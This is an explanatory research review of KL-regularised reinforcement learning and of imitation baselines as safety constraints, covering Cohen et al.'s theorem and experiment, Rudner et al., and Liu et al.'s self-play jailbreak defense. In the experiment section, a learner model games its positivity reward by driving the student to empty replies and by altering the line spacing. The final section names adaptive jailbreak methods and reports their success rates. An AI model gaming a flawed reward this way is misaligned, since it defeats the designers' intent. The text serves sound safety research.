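Designers often trust how certain people behave but can't write that behaviour down as a policy, so they train a model to imitate those people and use the model as the baseline. Keeping the learner close to the model doesn't guarantee that the learner's behaviour is close to the people's.

Suppose the people being imitated never take a certain action, but the imitator takes it once in 1,000 times. Imitation training hardly discourages this, because the error adds only 0.001 nats to the KL divergence from the people to the imitator. A learner kept within 0.1 nats of KL divergence from the imitator can take the action about 3.7% of the time, even though its KL divergence from the people is then infinite.

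Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that more data won't solve this problem, even for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers many possible explanations of the people's behaviour and weights them by the evidence. They assume that the stated reward is imperfect, so that a policy with nearly the highest possible reward would be unacceptable. The argument then has four steps:

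1. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator gives some probability to actions that the people would never take, because its data can't rule them out.
2. A learner trained to maximise reward can find these actions and take them much more often.
3. Policies with nearly the highest reward are simple, in the sense that a short computer program can describe them. The program only has to specify the reward and a search for actions that increase it.
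4. A Bayesian imitator that favours simple explanations is especially slow to rule out simple behaviour in new situations.

Their theorem makes this precise for Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction that uses every computable model. A model whose program is n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ.

For any event that has not yet happened, each model of the people has a variant that makes the same predictions until the event occurs and then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. If the change adds Δ bits to the program, the variant starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. The two models have made identical predictions so far, so past data cannot change that ratio. Once the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives the reward-maximising policy at least a 2^(−Δ) share of its probability. A learner can then follow that policy for the rest of its run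 with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats.

More training data barely helps. As simple events occur, the next new event takes a longer program to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Δ also does not depend on how long the learner will act, so a limit on each action is not enough, because the amount it permits adds up over a long run.

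The theorem doesn't identify a dangerous KL budget for a real system. Δ has to cover a description of the reward, the event and the search procedure, which could easily take hundreds of bits. Solomonoff induction also can't be computed, and the learner has to be capable enough to find the high-reward policy.

A limit on total variation would be worse than a KL limit. Cohen and colleagues show that a learner under a total variation limit adds probability only to actions that maximise the stated reward, even if the baseline imitates the people perfectly. Those actions may include ones the people never take, which any finite KL limit would rule out.

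### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. One copy played a student in a written conversation. Another copy, the learner, played the teacher and earned more reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as more positive. The baseline was the unmodified model. The learner had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments).

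They first tried the usual method, a fixed per-token KL penalty, but couldn't find a good coefficient. The learner ignored a weak penalty once it had found a rewarding strategy, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this also stopped the learner from making any progress. They therefore built the policy so that it could not exceed its budget.

The learner did well by saying nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and short exchanges left room for more rewards. Starting this pattern used much of the KL budget, but continuing it used very little, because a predictive model assigns high probability to a pattern continuing. A budget of 20 nats was also enough for the learner to change the line spacing to fit in more exchanges. In longer conversations, the proportion of empty messages stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20.

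With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, the unmodified model won 84.7% of comparisons with the 10-nat learner and 88.7% with the 20-nat learner. The 10-nat learner won 82.3% of comparisons with the 20-nat learner.

With a KL budget of 10 nats, a learner can always produce a pattern that the baseline produces in about 1 in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student. They conclude that the learner was probably further from the people who wrote the training text than from the model that imitated them. They base this on their judgement about the text, not on a count. The experiment also doesn't test the third step of the argument, because silence would be a simple strategy whether or not it earned a high reward. It does show that a learner can use a limited KL budget to switch to a simple and undesirable pattern, then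 follow it with little further KL divergence.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of models that the data still support and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns it. Suppose one model predicts that the people it imitates will choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, while another predicts 50% for each. The imitator then chooses A with 50% probability and B with 30%. The remaining 20% of the time, it asks a person what to do.

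If the set contains the true model of the people, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. The learner's KL divergence from the people is then no larger than its divergence from the imitator, so a limit on the divergence from the imitator also applies to the divergence from the people. Under such a limit, the learner can't take an action that the people never take.

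If the imitator considered the true model at the start, the designer can make the probability that this model stays in the set as close to 1 as desired. A larger set raises this probability but leads to more requests for help. These requests become rarer over time, in the sense that the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite.

Nobody can yet test this proposal on a language model, because there is no practical way to compute the imitator. Cohen and colleagues mention approximating it with a group of separately trained models, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since all the models might miss the same explanation. The method would also keep the learner from using good strategies that the people being imitated would never have thought of.

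Real imitators can also make the opposite mistake. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied neural networks that imitate experts at simulated movement and hand-control tasks. In each situation, the network predicts an average action and how much actions will vary around it. Away from the experts' examples, the predicted variation often shrank almost to zero, so the network was most confident in unfamiliar situations.

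A KL penalty then becomes extremely strong in these unfamiliar situations. If the learner and the baseline have the same spread s, and their average actions differ by 1, the KL divergence is 1/(2s²), which is 0.5 when s is 1 and 50 when s is 0.1. The penalty pulls the learner hard towards baseline actions that may be poor guesses, and training becomes slow and unstable.

Rudner and colleagues solved this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain further from its data. The learner then did much better, because the penalty was weak wherever the baseline had little data. But Cohen and colleagues expect a capable learner with a flawed reward to misbehave in those same situations. When an imitator accurately represents its uncertainty, a KL penalty has less force in new situations, so safety there depends more on the reward.

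### Language models and hostile users

Some users try to get harmful answers from language models, so developers need models that withstand attacks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to disguise whether it is harmful, and the defender answers the rewritten request. A separate model labels the request and the answer. The defender earns reward for avoiding harmful answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker earns the opposite reward.

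Their theorem concerns a simplified game in which an unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe answer scores at least 0. It states that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely. A defender that refuses everything always scores at least 0, so the value of the game is at least 0. An equilibrium policy guarantees the defender at least that value against any attacker. If some prompt always produced an unsafe answer, an attacker could use it every time and the defender would score −1, which contradicts the guarantee.

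This argument works if the defender always gives the same answer to the same prompt. When a language model samples words partly at random, as is usual, the guarantee applies only to the average score for each prompt. Up to half the answers to a prompt could be unsafe if the safe ones scored 1. "Safe" also means safe according to the scoring model. Liu and colleagues note that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training will reach one.

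The training objective includes a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, and the baseline is the model before this training. The theorem omits the penalty, which can shift the equilibrium, especially if the baseline answers many harmful requests.

In practice, the penalty seems too weak to hold the model to such a baseline. If a safe answer's reward is 1 higher than an unsafe one's, the exponential tilt at this coefficient multiplies the odds in favour of the safe answer by e¹⁰⁰. In one test, a baseline Llama model with its safety training removed gave harmful answers to 99.1% of disguised harmful requests. After self-play, the rate was 24.0%. The short training run, at most 200 steps with a low learning rate, may do more than the penalty to keep the model near its starting point.

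The next table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after training for three sizes of Qwen2.5. WildJailbreak is a fixed set of disguised requests. The other three are methods that adapt to the model under attack. PAIR repeatedly refines a prompt, AutoDAN searches for one by optimisation, and X-Teaming plans a multi-turn conversation.

| Model size | WildJailbreak | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
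|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 86.6 → 53.9 | 29.7 → 14.8 | 51.8 → 45.2 | 88 → 62 |
| 7 billion | 86.4 → 48.9 | 30.5 → 18.5 | 55.5 → 33.6 | 88 → 80 |
| 14 billion | 74.2 → 37.2 | 21.8 → 10.8 | 17.0 → 10.5 | 76 → 66 |

Self-play made every model safer, but all of them remained far from the theorem's equilibrium, and X-Teaming still succeeded in most attempts. The Go results suggest a harder test, in which researchers freeze the finished model and train a new attacker against it.

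Training against a changing attacker worked better than training on a fixed set of attacks. On WildJailbreak, attacks on the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded 37.2% of the time after training against a changing attacker, compared with 50.5% after training on the fixed set. Self-play, which trains the attacker and defender together, also produced more varied attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained only the attacker, against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

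Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour. Alongside self-play, they trained it to reproduce answers the original model had given to ordinary requests. Without this extra training, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell further, to 27.2%, but the 14-billion-parameter model's score on an instruction-following test dropped from 38.1% to 21.0%. The original model scored 36.9%.
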